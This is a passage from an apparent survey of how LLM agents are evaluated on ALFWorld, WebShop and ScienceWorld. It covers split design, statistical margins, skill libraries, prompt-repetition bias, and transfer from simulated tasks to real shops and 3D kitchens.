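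Users who change their minds normally say so, and two papers test how agents respond. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) turns tasks into conversations in which the user's request changes, and grades the agent against the final request. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a customer-service agent takes to adapt to a new goal. Neither paper uses ALFWorld, WebShop or ScienceWorld.

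### Two cellphones in the safe

One possible remedy is to make the agent repeat the task before it acts. Liu and colleagues collected episodes in which GPT-5.4 began every response by restating the task, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. As training continued, the model's attention to the task description still fell, and it repeated old actions more often.

In one ALFWorld case, the new task is "put two cellphone in safe". The agent is at drawer 1, holding cellphone 1, and the list of available actions includes going to the safe. The trained model correctly restates the task but then puts the phone in the drawer, as the agent in the original episode had done.

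The correct solution takes seven commands: go to the safe, open it, put the first phone in, go to shelf 1, take the second phone, return to the safe and put that phone in too. Liu and colleagues ran these commands in the game and confirmed that they complete the task. The model could still recover by taking the phone back out of the drawer, and the experiment measures only the next action. But the case shows that an agent can state its goal accurately and then ignore it, so a correct restatement of the goal in its written reasoning is weak evidence that the goal determined what it did.

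### Training the model to notice a different task

Liu and colleagues then changed the training loss so that a model pays a penalty if it stops distinguishing between tasks. They call the method TPNLL (task-perturbed negative log-likelihood). For each training example, it measures how improbable the recorded response is under the original task and under a similar but different one. Write these losses as L(original) and L(other), where a larger number means a less probable response. The method compares their ratio with the same ratio in a frozen copy of the model from before training:

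ρ = L(other) / L(original)

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ(before training) − log ρ(now))

For instance, suppose the losses before training are 1.0 for the original task and 1.5 for the other task, so ρ = 1.5. Ordinary training might lower them to 0.20 and 0.22. The model then assigns the response almost the same probability under both tasks, and ρ falls to 1.1. The penalty is 0.3 × (log 1.5 − log 1.1), or about 0.09. If the loss under the other task had fallen only to 0.40, ρ would be 2 and there would be no penalty.

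The trained models were tested on kinds of task missing from their training data, which in ALFWorld were the cooling and two-object tasks.

| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.9% | 25.4% | 47.3% | 42.5% |
| With the penalty | 59.4% | 32.3% | 51.0% | 47.6% |

The ScienceWorld gain is the most convincing because results there varied by less than one point between training runs. In ALFWorld, the standard deviation with ordinary fine-tuning was 4.4 points, about as large as the gain. The average also rose for Qwen3-14B (from 47.1% to 52.6%) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 36.8% to 40.1%).

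The other task has to be similar to the original. When Liu and colleagues chose it at random, the gains mostly disappeared, perhaps because the model is already unlikely to give a shopping response to an unrelated request and so has little to learn. The penalty also made the models repeat old actions less often, so the results support the idea that ignoring the goal makes agents somewhat less successful on new tasks. But the gain of five points is modest, and Qwen3-8B still failed more than half of the new tasks.

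### ReAct's worked examples

Earlier research kept the goal intact and changed the worked examples instead. Both examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts showed the same kind of task the model was about to attempt. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked whether the model's success came from its reasoning or from the close match between the examples and the task. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) extended the study to WebShop and more models in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*.

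| Model | Both examples match the task type | One matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 26.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60.0% | 6.6% |

The content of the thoughts mattered much less. Replacing them with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step" lowered success for Claude 3 Opus (from 56.6% to 30%) and GPT-3.5-Instruct (from 50.7% to 41%). It raised success for GPT-4 (from 26.7% to 36.6%) and, slightly, for GPT-3.5-Turbo (from 27.6% to 30%). Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples.

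Some of the collapse may be due to the wording of commands. ReAct's prompts don't list the admissible actions, so the model learns the wording from the examples. A model that has to clean a bowl after seeing only examples of cooling has never seen a "clean" command, and ALFWorld rejects commands that don't follow its phrasing. GPT-4o scored zero in every version of the experiment because it wrote justifications around its commands, so the program couldn't parse them.

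Wording can't explain why GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to place two objects after seeing examples of placing one. The commands are the same, and the model only had to do the job twice. This is the study's strongest evidence that the examples, more than the stated goal, determined what the model did.

The WebShop half of the study is less useful because every model scored 8% or less with every prompt, far below ReAct's original 40%. Scores that low leave almost no room for a change in the prompt to show an effect.

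These experiments date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated them directly on models from 2025 or 2026. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that newer models need matching examples much less. Their standard prompts contain the task, the history and the available actions but no worked examples. With these prompts, GPT-5.6-Sol completed 94.7% of its ALFWorld tasks, and even Qwen3-8B completed 72.0%.

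*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) provides the closest newer evidence on whether examples should resemble the question, though it covers question answering, not agents. Choosing similar examples helped on a non-reasoning task but not on reasoning tasks, where a similar-looking question may need a different procedure.

That leaves open whether the wrong examples would mislead a current agent. One could test this directly by showing GPT-5.6-Sol two episodes of examining a book under a lamp and then asking it to clean a bowl. The prompt would have to include the admissible actions, so that a failure couldn't be due to unfamiliar commands.

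## Seen and unseen tasks

How far success on held-out tasks carries over to other new tasks depends on how the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks.

### Three ways a task can be new

Suppose an agent has practised cleaning bowls in one kitchen. Researchers could then give it a new instance (the same kitchen, with the bowl in a different cabinet), new surroundings (a kitchen it has never visited) or a new kind of task (frying an egg). An agent that has memorised a list of commands will fail when the bowl is in a different cabinet. If it has learned the routine "find it, take it, wash it, put it away", it can clean a bowl in any kitchen that has a sink. Only frying an egg requires it to work out a new sequence of steps, so new kinds of task are the best test of planning.

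| Held-out set | Instances | Surroundings | Kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen | Familiar goals, objects moved | Same rooms | Same six |
| ALFWorld, unseen | New goals, some with familiar pairs of object and destination | New rooms | Same six |
| WebShop, test | New requests | Same shop | Same |
| ScienceWorld, development and test | New variations, some with new substances, animals or plants | Same house, different contents | Same 30 |

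None of the official splits keeps an entire type of task out of training, so researchers who want to test agents on unseen task types have to make their own split, as Liu, Lin and colleagues did for their fine-tuning experiments.

### What each benchmark holds out

A seen task in ALFWorld repeats a combination of task type, object, destination and room from training, but the objects differ in position, number and appearance. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of two blue pencils on a shelf where the training game had three red ones in a drawer. The text version doesn't mention colours, so for a text agent only the pencils' location and number change.

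The unseen tasks always take place in new rooms with different furniture and layouts. This is a bigger change for a robot that has to steer around the furniture than for a text agent, which crosses any room with one "go to" command and mainly sees a different opening list.

Shridhar and colleagues also tested new wording by training BUTLER on template goals and then giving it goals written by people. The new goals included 66 verbs and 189 nouns that were not in its training goals, such as "chill" and "rag". In the 3D simulator, its success rate fell from 19% to 8% in seen rooms and from 10% to 3% in unseen ones. Today's language models would probably handle the rewording much better.

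WebShop has no unseen split. Yao and colleagues randomly divided their 12,087 requests into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing, so the test requests come from the same crowd workers, cover the same five product categories and use the same shop and scoring program as the training requests. They suggested that future work could split the requests by product category, but considered the random split hard enough for the time. That was reasonable when the best agent succeeded on 29% of requests, but is less so now that trained agents succeed on about 80%. Training an agent on fashion, makeup, electronics and furniture and testing it on food, for example, would help show whether it had learned to match listings to requests or had mostly learned the vocabulary of particular kinds of product.

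ScienceWorld puts half of each task's variations in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, or about 3,600, 1,800 and 1,800 variations across all tasks. Wang and colleagues sorted the variations so that the development and test sets both include critical items missing from training, such as a substance to melt.

How new a substance is depends on the agent. If the training set covers ice and butter and the test asks for lead, an agent trained only on ScienceWorld has never encountered the word. A language model was trained on a lot of text about lead, and the procedure is nearly the same as for ice and butter, although a metal may need something hotter than the kitchen stove. Only the tasks with made-up names, such as "unknown substance B", are new to every model.

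### Unseen rooms aren't always harder

BUTLER's results by task type show that the unseen split can be easier than the seen one. The table gives results for the separate agents that Shridhar and colleagues trained for each type, under both of their methods for choosing among training runs.

| Task type | Seen, run chosen by training score | Unseen, same run | Seen, best run for that split | Unseen, best run for that split |
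|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 61% | 46% | 69% | 50% |
| Examine in light | 39% | 22% | 69% | 39% |
| Clean and place | 44% | 39% | 67% | 74% |
| Heat and place | 81% | 74% | 88% | 83% |
| Cool and place | 60% | 100% | 76% | 91% |
| Pick two and place | 29% | 24% | 54% | 65% |

The cooling agent solved 60% of the seen tasks and all of the unseen ones. For cleaning and two-object tasks, which split is harder depends on how the run was chosen, so we can conclude very little from those gaps.

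The agent solved all 21 unseen cooling tasks but only 15 of the 25 seen ones, and the gap is probably more than luck. If its ten failures had fallen at random among the 46 tasks, the chance of all ten landing in the seen set would be less than one in a thousand. Even allowing for the six task types in which such a gap could have appeared, the unseen cooling tasks were almost certainly easier for this agent. They all need a fridge, so they take place in unseen kitchens, and a few convenient kitchens might be enough to explain the result.

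ALFWorld's hand-written expert, which learns nothing from the training rooms, also does better on the unseen games (90.3% against 83.6%). An agent that scores the same on both splits may therefore still be worse at handling new rooms.

Two 2026 papers report results for recent language models on both the seen and unseen splits. *SKILLPYRAMID* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an organised library of written instructions, called skills. *COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent together with a world model. Both include ordinary ReAct agents for comparison.

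| Agent | Trained on ALFWorld? | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | No | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1, ReAct | No | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReAct | No | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, ReAct | No | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | No | 83.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | No | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | Yes | 62.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | Yes | 67.9% | 57.6% |
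| Qwen3-4B, CoMAP | Yes | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, CoMAP | Yes | 88.6% | 86.7% |

(The first four rows are from Xiong and colleagues and the rest from Liu, Wang and colleagues.)

For a model that hasn't trained on ALFWorld, the seen rooms are no more familiar than the unseen ones. The gaps in the first six rows are three points or less and go in both directions, so they reflect chance and small differences in difficulty.

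Small models trained by imitation do score lower in unseen rooms than in seen ones, by 17 points for Qwen3-4B and 10 for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that copying recorded episodes makes them depend on the rooms in the recordings. CoMAP's further training almost removes the gap. The 10-point figure is shaky, though, because the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored four points higher in unseen rooms than in seen ones when it first predicted the result of each action.

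### How ScienceWorld's development set became "seen"

Several papers report "seen" and "unseen" results for ScienceWorld too, although its designers didn't divide the held-out tasks that way. The labels go back at least to *Trial and Error* (2024), which trained Llama-2-7B on all three benchmarks. It used "seen" for held-out tasks of types that appear in training and "unseen" for a test set with "critical unseen task variations". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) lists 194 seen and 211 unseen tasks, and treats the unseen set as a test of generalisation beyond the training distribution.

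Xiong and colleagues report that the 194 "seen" tasks in ScienceWorld come from the development set and the 211 "unseen" tasks come from the test set. But Wang and colleagues designed both sets to contain substances, animals and plants that are missing from training, and all the task types appear in training. So a drop from "seen" to "unseen" is a difference between two held-out samples built the same way.

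Models that were never trained on ScienceWorld also do worse on the "unseen" tasks, so those sets (211 tasks in one paper and 151 in the other) are probably just a bit harder. GPT-5.4 gets 58.1% on the "seen" tasks and 53.4% on the "unseen" ones, and the other six large untrained models in the two papers lose between two and about five points. The untrained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B lose only about one point, but they solve fewer than 10% of the tasks in either set. The Qwen3-8B model trained by imitation loses 6.9 points, two or three more than the large untrained models in the same paper.

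The split between seen and unseen tasks affects what a paper can claim about generalisation. Xiong and colleagues say their method's advantage is especially clear on unseen tasks, where it averages 84.8 against 58.1 for ReAct. Half of that average comes from the 211 ScienceWorld tasks.

The number of test tasks varies as well.

| Source | ALFWorld, seen and unseen | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
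| Original papers | 140 and 134 | About 1,800 | 500 |
| *Agentic Critical Training* | 140 and 134 | 149 | 500 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 140 and 134 | 194 and 211 | 200 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 140 and 171 | 194 and 151 | 210 |

Some studies use even smaller samples, with 90 ScienceWorld tasks in Lu and colleagues, 128 WebShop requests in Zhang and colleagues, and 100 in Zhu and colleagues. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe their sample sizes as the standard protocol, but ALFWorld has only 134 unseen tasks, so the source of the other 37 in their sample is unclear. Their 3,119 ALFWorld training tasks are also fewer than the official 3,553.

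A smaller ScienceWorld test set can weight the tasks more evenly. In the full set, the largest task has 1,400 variations and supplies about 350 of the 1,800 test episodes, so it accounts for nearly a fifth of the average score. *Agentic Critical Training* uses at most five variations of each task, which gives all 30 tasks about equal weight.

The 211-task set has a greater drawback, because it covers only 24 of the 30 task types. If these are the same 24 that Jung and Jung used, the set called "unseen" leaves out most of the tasks with made-up names, whose answers no model could have seen.

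### What 134 tasks can show

A success rate on a sample of tasks is only an estimate of the rate on all tasks of that kind. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is the measured rate p, plus or minus

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of tasks. At 90% on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/134), or about five points. An agent that scores 90% could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 85% to 95%.

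| Test tasks | Margin at 50% | Margin at 80% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 134 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The formula doesn't work for a score of 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. After a perfect score on n tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. An agent that solves all 134 games could therefore fail as many as about one in 45 new games.

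Results for single types of task are much noisier. For the 17 unseen two-object tasks, the margin at 80% is 19 points.

The difference between seen and unseen scores carries the uncertainty of both. At a success rate of about 80%, scores on the two ALFWorld splits have to differ by nearly 10 points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's 17-point loss after imitation learning is unlikely to be due to chance, while Qwen3-8B's 10-point loss is borderline.

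Two agents can be compared more precisely when they play the same games, because they share any luck in the choice of games. Xiong and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Codex solved 118 of the unseen games (88.1%) without their skills and 123 (91.8%) with them. In the best case for the skills, the agent won five new games and lost none it had won before. If the skills made no difference, each of those five games was equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way one time in 16. Even this best case is therefore weak evidence. If the agent had won ten new games and lost five, the difference could easily be due to chance.

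Xiong and colleagues ran their agent three times and found a standard deviation of 1.3 points on the unseen ALFWorld tasks. This measures how much the score varies when the same agent plays the same games again. A claim about new tasks depends on how much the score would vary with 134 different games, which repeated runs on the same games don't measure.

### Public tasks and pretrained models

BUTLER was trained on little besides ALFWorld's training games, so the held-out games were clearly new to it. Shridhar and colleagues found that with too few training games, it quickly overfitted and scored zero on the held-out ones. Current language models, however, are trained on a large part of the public web, which may include the benchmarks themselves. The benchmarks' code and tasks are public, papers reprint sample episodes, and ScienceWorld provides expert solutions for every variation, including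 those in the test set.

From this material, a model could learn the rules and the wording of commands, the usual places for objects, or the solutions to particular test tasks. Only learning the solutions would make a high score meaningless, but the rest would also give the model an advantage it wouldn't have in a new simulation.

The indirect evidence is against wholesale memorisation, at least in the models researchers have examined. GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen2.5 model both had trouble with the wording of ALFWorld's commands. GPT-5.1 needed about nine steps for each unseen game it solved, compared with roughly 5.6 for an agent that knew where everything was. So it still had to search in many games, though it may well have known the rules in advance.

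Researchers could easily test whether a model remembers ALFWorld's public games. They could keep the unseen rooms and placement rules, shuffle the objects again, and compare scores on the public and new games. Lower scores on the new games would suggest that the model remembered the public ones. Kumar and colleagues came close to this test when they changed how often objects appear in each place, and unaided agents did worse. But their change also altered which search order was best, so the result doesn't separate memory of particular games from good general guesses. An equivalent test for WebShop would use new requests for newly listed products.

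### Skills from the same kinds of task

An agent with a skill library carries lessons from earlier tasks in its prompt. Xiong and colleagues built a separate library for each benchmark from its training tasks alone, with 65 skills for ALFWorld, 913 for ScienceWorld and 71 for WebShop. This keeps the test tasks out of the initial libraries, but a library written from the six kinds of ALFWorld chore will still cover the same six chores in a new room.

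Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show how much skills can help agents in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*. Qwen3.5-9B solved 15.7% of ALFWorld tasks without skills and 66.4% with skills written as text. Without skills, Google's Gemma-4-31B solved 96% of simple placing tasks but none of the 23 heating tasks. With skills, it solved 78% of the heating tasks. One skill, Appliance Preparer, explains when to open or close a microwave or fridge. On WebShop, where the procedure is short and the hard part is judging products, Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.0% without skills and 13.5% with them.

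These agents use instructions that somebody gave them. The gain shows that written instructions transfer to new rooms, but not that the agents could have worked out the procedure themselves.

SkillPyramid also learns during the test. After each task it solves, the agent turns its solution into a new skill, which it can use on later test tasks. If it fails, it discards the draft. The simulation's verdict on one test task therefore helps with the next, and the last task in the sequence is less new than the first. On the seen ALFWorld tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, Xiong and colleagues compared versions of the system:

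| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no skills | 66.4% | 93 |
| ReAct with an unorganised skill list | 75.7% | 106 |
| SkillPyramid, frozen before the test | 76.4% | 107 |
| SkillPyramid, learning during the test | 81.4% | 114 |

Organising the skills into a hierarchy instead of a plain list helped the agent solve one more task when the library was frozen. Most of the improvement appeared only when the agent could learn from the test tasks. A company might want an agent it uses every day to learn this way, but a score that includes such learning doesn't measure how well the agent handles tasks it hasn't seen before.

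### When a skill repeats a word

Skill text can also push an agent towards the wrong action, which Yang, Xiong and colleagues call procedural exposure bias. "Exposure" here means repetition inside the prompt, not test tasks leaking into training data.

They took 165 moments from the middle of successful ALFWorld games. For each one they chose a distractor, an action related to the task but impossible at that moment, such as opening the microwave. They then edited the five skills in the prompt so that the distractor's key word, in this case "microwave", appeared 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. Filler kept the total word count the same, and the state of the game didn't change.

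The more often the word appeared, the more probability the models gave to the impossible action. For Qwen3.5-9B, each repetition roughly doubled that probability on average (the log-probability rose by 0.74). Replacing the key word with a neutral one reduced the preference for the impossible action, while replacing an unrelated word of the same frequency made little difference. The effect was weaker when the model received the same text as an image, with a rise of 0.47 per repetition.

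A second experiment used 185 moments and a competing action that the game would accept. Each repetition in text made the model about 0.9 percentage points more likely to choose that action, or about seven points over eight repetitions. With images, the rise was about two points.

The wrong choice reduced performance moderately. Qwen3.5-9B played on from the same moment after either the original action or the competing one. With four repetitions in the text, it finished 40.5% of the games after the original action and 30.3% after the competing one. When it finished a game both ways, the competing action added about two steps.

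Whole-game results are less clear. For all four models tested, agents with image skills had a higher average success rate across the three benchmarks than agents with text skills. But on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate was 70.1% with image skills and 66.4% with text skills, a difference of five games out of 134. Yang, Xiong and colleagues say these results don't establish whether the weaker bias explains the advantage. Their breakdown by task type is also unreliable for this model. They list its success rate on heating tasks as 57.14%, which matches 12 out of 21 but is impossible with ALFWorld's 23 heating tasks.

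The official splits are poorly suited to detecting this bias. In a test with the same six kinds of chore, the agent often needs the appliance named most in the skills, so following the repeated word may do little harm. It would probably do more harm on a kind of task that the library doesn't cover, where the agent would have to ignore familiar words and work out what to do from the state of the room.

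## Simulated tasks as a proxy for real ones

Researchers use simulated tasks as a proxy for real ones, which are slower, more expensive or riskier to test. Whether a benchmark is a good proxy depends on what people want to conclude from its scores. ALFWorld's unseen games take place in new rooms, but within the same simulated environment, and WebShop's test requests use the same shop as its training requests.

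### Rates, rankings and failures

Calling a simulation a good proxy can mean that an agent would succeed about as often on real tasks, or only that the better agent in the simulation would also be better on real tasks. It can also mean that agents fail for the same reasons in both, so that correcting a mistake in the simulation also corrects a real one.

A simulation can rank agents correctly without predicting their real success rates, and it can match a real success rate even when the agent fails for different reasons. Suppose three agents succeed on 90%, 70% and 50% of simulated shopping tasks, and on 45%, 30% and 20% of real ones. The simulation overstates every success rate by at least a factor of two, but it puts the agents in the right order. That is enough for choosing between the agents, but not for deciding whether to let the best one shop unsupervised. Now suppose a fourth agent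 succeeds on 60% of tasks in both settings, but fails in the simulation because it runs out of steps and on real sites because it gets stuck on login pages. The rates match by coincidence, and teaching the agent to use fewer steps would raise only its simulated score.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Same success rate | One agent, tested on closely matched tasks in both places, with enough tasks for a small margin of error |
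| Same ranking | Several agents of different quality, all tested in both places |
| Same failures | Failed episodes from both places, sorted into categories by the same rules |

### ALFWorld: from text to a 3D kitchen

Shridhar and colleagues tested whether BUTLER could use what it learned in the text game to do the same chores in 3D. They left its text component unchanged and added two programs to connect it to the robot. The first detects the objects in the camera image and uses a template to turn their names into a sentence like those in the text game. The second carries out BUTLER's commands. For "go to microwave 1", it finds the microwave on a ready-made map of the room, works out the shortest path and issues the small movements.

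| Test of the agent trained in text | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| 3D simulator | 19% | 10% |
| 3D simulator, perfect vision and navigation | 37% | 26% |
| 3D simulator, goals written by people | 8% | 3% |

In 3D the agent lost about half of its successes in seen rooms and over two thirds in unseen rooms. For the third row, Shridhar and colleagues gave it the simulator's own list of visible objects and let it teleport between places. This restored 18 of the 21 lost points in seen rooms and 16 of the 25 in unseen rooms, so most of the loss came from seeing and moving around, which the text game does for the agent. Physical constraints probably explain much of the rest. For example, the text game may let the agent put a large pot in a small microwave, but the 3D simulator doesn't.

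The 3D results also change which chores look easy. These are the success rates in seen rooms for the agents that Shridhar and colleagues trained separately on each kind of task:

| Task type | Text game | 3D simulator | 3D, perfect vision and navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and place | 88% | 17% | 60% |
| Cool and place | 76% | 5% | 41% |
| Pick and place | 69% | 30% | 53% |
| Examine in light | 69% | 10% | 22% |
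| Clean and place | 67% | 32% | 44% |
| Pick two and place | 54% | 15% | 32% |

Heating and cooling were the easiest chores in text. In 3D, cleaning and simple placing were easiest, and cooling was the hardest. There are only 13 to 35 tasks of each kind, so small differences mean little, but cooling's fall from 76% to 5% is much too large to be chance. The text scores would have been a poor guide to which chores to give the robot.

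There is less evidence on whether agents rank in the same order in 3D as in text. BUTLER beat a version of itself trained only on recorded episodes by 30 points in the text game, and it also won in 3D, by 19% to 6% in seen rooms and 10% to 5% in unseen ones. But this is a single pair of agents, and methods that differ by three points in text could easily rank in the opposite order in 3D.

Another experiment does support training agents in text. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent only in the text game, one only in 3D and one in a mixture of the two, each for 50,000 episodes. They tested all three in 3D with perfect vision and navigation.

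| Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| 3D only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
| Mixture | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

The agent trained in text did better in unseen rooms than the agent trained in 3D, even though the test took place in 3D. The gap was 15 games out of 134, which is about the smallest that would be hard to attribute to chance, and each agent's score is its best result during training. The 3D agent did better in seen rooms, but its lead is well within chance. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that text lets an agent concentrate on the task without dealing with collisions and other physical failures. Text is also faster, with 50,000 episodes taking about 2.3 hours, compared with 15 hours in 3D.

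The 3D kitchen is itself a simulation. The robot in THOR has no arm, and "pick up" is a single call to the simulator that needs only the outline of the object in the image. The robot also starts each episode with a map of the furniture, which Shridhar and colleagues call a strong assumption. Their experiments therefore measure transfer from a simple simulation to a more detailed one. A real kitchen would add wet bowls, poor lighting and people getting in the way.

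### WebShop's agents on Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues tested their WebShop agents on two real shopping sites, amazon.com and ebay.com, without further training. They gave 100 of the test requests to the script and the two trained agents, and asked crowd workers to shop for the same requests.

A program fetched each live page, extracted the title, price and options, and displayed them as a WebShop page. It then converted the agent's choice into a web address. The agents therefore used Amazon's products and search engine but never saw the advertisements and layout of Amazon's own pages. Only searches and page visits reached the live sites; selecting options and clicking "Buy" happened inside the program, so nobody bought anything. Yao and colleagues scored the choices by hand with WebShop's formula.

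| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation learning | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 50.0% (experts 59.6%) | 65% | 40% |

The trained agents' success rates on Amazon are within four points of their WebShop rates. With 100 requests, the margin of error is almost nine points either way, so the true rates could be equal or moderately different. The rates on eBay are about eight points lower. Yao and colleagues note that eBay doesn't sell some products, such as certain foods, and that its search engine sometimes returned nothing for long queries. The script's rate doubled on Amazon, probably because Amazon's search engine is better than WebShop's keyword matching.

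The evidence on rankings is weaker than the average scores suggest. Yao and colleagues say the trained agents beat the script by a wide margin on both sites, which is true of the average score (61.5 and 65.9 on Amazon, against 45.8 for the script). But on Amazon, the imitation agent's success rate was only eight points higher than the script's, and with 100 requests that gap could be due to chance. The two trained agents' success rates never differed by more than two points anywhere, so the test can't show whether the live sites would rank them the same way as the simulator.

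The simulation matches the live sites most closely in how the agent fails. In both, reinforcement learning made the agent better at finding the right kind of product but worse at selecting options. The share of requested options that the agent selected fell from 53.7% to 47.0% on Amazon and from 52.3% to 39.5% on eBay, while its scores for attributes and product type rose. People selected 76.3% of the requested options on Amazon.

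In one recorded episode on Amazon, the imitation agent looked for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. It opened one product, went back, searched again and chose a shade whose title gives the size as 36 by 72 inches. It then selected white and bought it. The agents made this kind of mistake in WebShop too.

For the agents of 2022, the live test gives good support to the claim about failures and moderate support to the claim about rates. It provides little evidence about rankings, except that people did far better than all the agents.

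Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LASER*, repeated the Amazon test with an agent based on GPT-4. LASER treats shopping as movement between a few kinds of page, with separate instructions and a list of permitted actions for each. It also keeps a list of products it has rejected and picks one of them if it runs out of steps. It succeeded on 50.0% of the 500 WebShop requests and on 62.0% of 100 requests on Amazon. Ma and colleagues attributed the higher rate on Amazon to its stronger search engine.

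LASER's result was close to the 65% that people had achieved on Amazon a year earlier, and with 100 requests each, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Most of LASER's WebShop episodes took only three steps: search, select and buy. In such a short task, a simulation has few chances to differ from the real site. Ma and colleagues also stopped the agent when it decided to buy, because a real purchase can be hard to undo.

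Together, the two studies put the agents in roughly the same order in WebShop and on Amazon, with LASER first, the trained agents of 2022 second and the script last. But these agents are very different and the gaps between them are large. The order may not hold as well for the trained agents of 2026, which succeed on about 80% of WebShop requests and differ from each other by only a few points. A live test would also have to show how much of their gain comes from learning the quirks of WebShop's scoring program.

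### Other shopping tests on live sites

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a review of benchmarks for shopping agents, reports that in later, broader studies on live websites, agents complete far fewer tasks than earlier results suggested. It also notes that these failures are hard to interpret, because a live test mixes the agent's own mistakes with cases where the site blocked an action or left out information.

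A simulation can come much closer to a real shop if researchers copy a particular one. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had coding agents explore live online shops and build working copies. For three copies, which they call twins, they used the real product data and changed only details such as names and contact information. They then gave GPT-5 the same tasks on the real shops and their twins.

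| Kind of task | Real shop | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Find a product by its exact title | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Find a similar product | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Filter products | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Long tasks with several steps | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 72.4% |

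The overall rates on the real shops and the twins are almost identical, and the order of difficulty is nearly the same. The most common mistake on both was missing a page that the task required the agent to visit, which made up 40.0% of failures on the real shops and 41.7% on the twins. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also did about equally well on both versions.

The overall results match partly because differences on some tasks cancel out. Looking up the returns policy was much easier on the twins, where policy pages are shorter, and the long tasks were slightly harder. GPT-5 also judged whether each run had succeeded, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both columns and make them look more alike.

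In 26.8% of matched runs, the agent succeeded on only one of the two shops, simulated or real. If the outcomes were independent, that figure would be about 40% (0.727 × 0.276 + 0.273 × 0.724). Success on the simulated shop is therefore useful but far from conclusive evidence that the agent would succeed at the same task on the real one. Even a perfect copy would leave some disagreement, because the same agent doesn't always get the same result on the same site. Running each task twice on the real shops would show how much.

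WebShop takes its products from Amazon but has its own search engine and only four kinds of page, so it isn't a copy of any real shop. ShopGym's results, which show what a careful copy can do, therefore don't show how well WebShop's scores transfer to real shops.

### ScienceWorld's warning about the real world

Wang and colleagues say nobody should use agents trained in ScienceWorld to give real-world advice. They made the simulated house safer than a real one, so an agent that boils a substance over a campfire can't burn itself. They also say people shouldn't use an agent's actions to show students safe procedure.

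The simplified physics also removes some of the judgement that a real experiment needs. A bulb in ScienceWorld is either on or off, whereas in a real circuit a pencil lead might make it glow dimly, and the agent would have to decide whether that counts as conducting.

All the experiments Wang and colleagues describe take place inside the simulator. A direct test of transfer could have an agent give written instructions to a person with a real battery, a bulb and a set of unlabelled objects, then compare the agent's success rate with its rate in ScienceWorld.

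The low success rates on DiscoveryWorld, Ai2's newer benchmark, suggest that a high ScienceWorld score doesn't guarantee success on harder simulated research. But DiscoveryWorld is also a simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how well either score predicts performance in a real laboratory.

### What the simulations leave out

| What is missing | In the simulation | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
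| The movements inside an action | One "heat" command warms a potato in ALFWorld | A robot has to open the microwave, put the potato in, close the door and start it |
| Unpredictable results | A WebShop query always returns the same 50 products | A live shop may show different pages to different visitors |
| Harmful mistakes | A ScienceWorld agent can't burn itself | A person following its instructions can |
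| A user to ask | WebShop's agent has only the written request | A shopper can say which of two colours they prefer |
| A changing catalogue | WebShop's products come from a single collection | Products sell out and prices change |
| Long projects | Patrol, a simple script, finishes an ALFWorld chore in about ten steps | Running a shop goes on for months |

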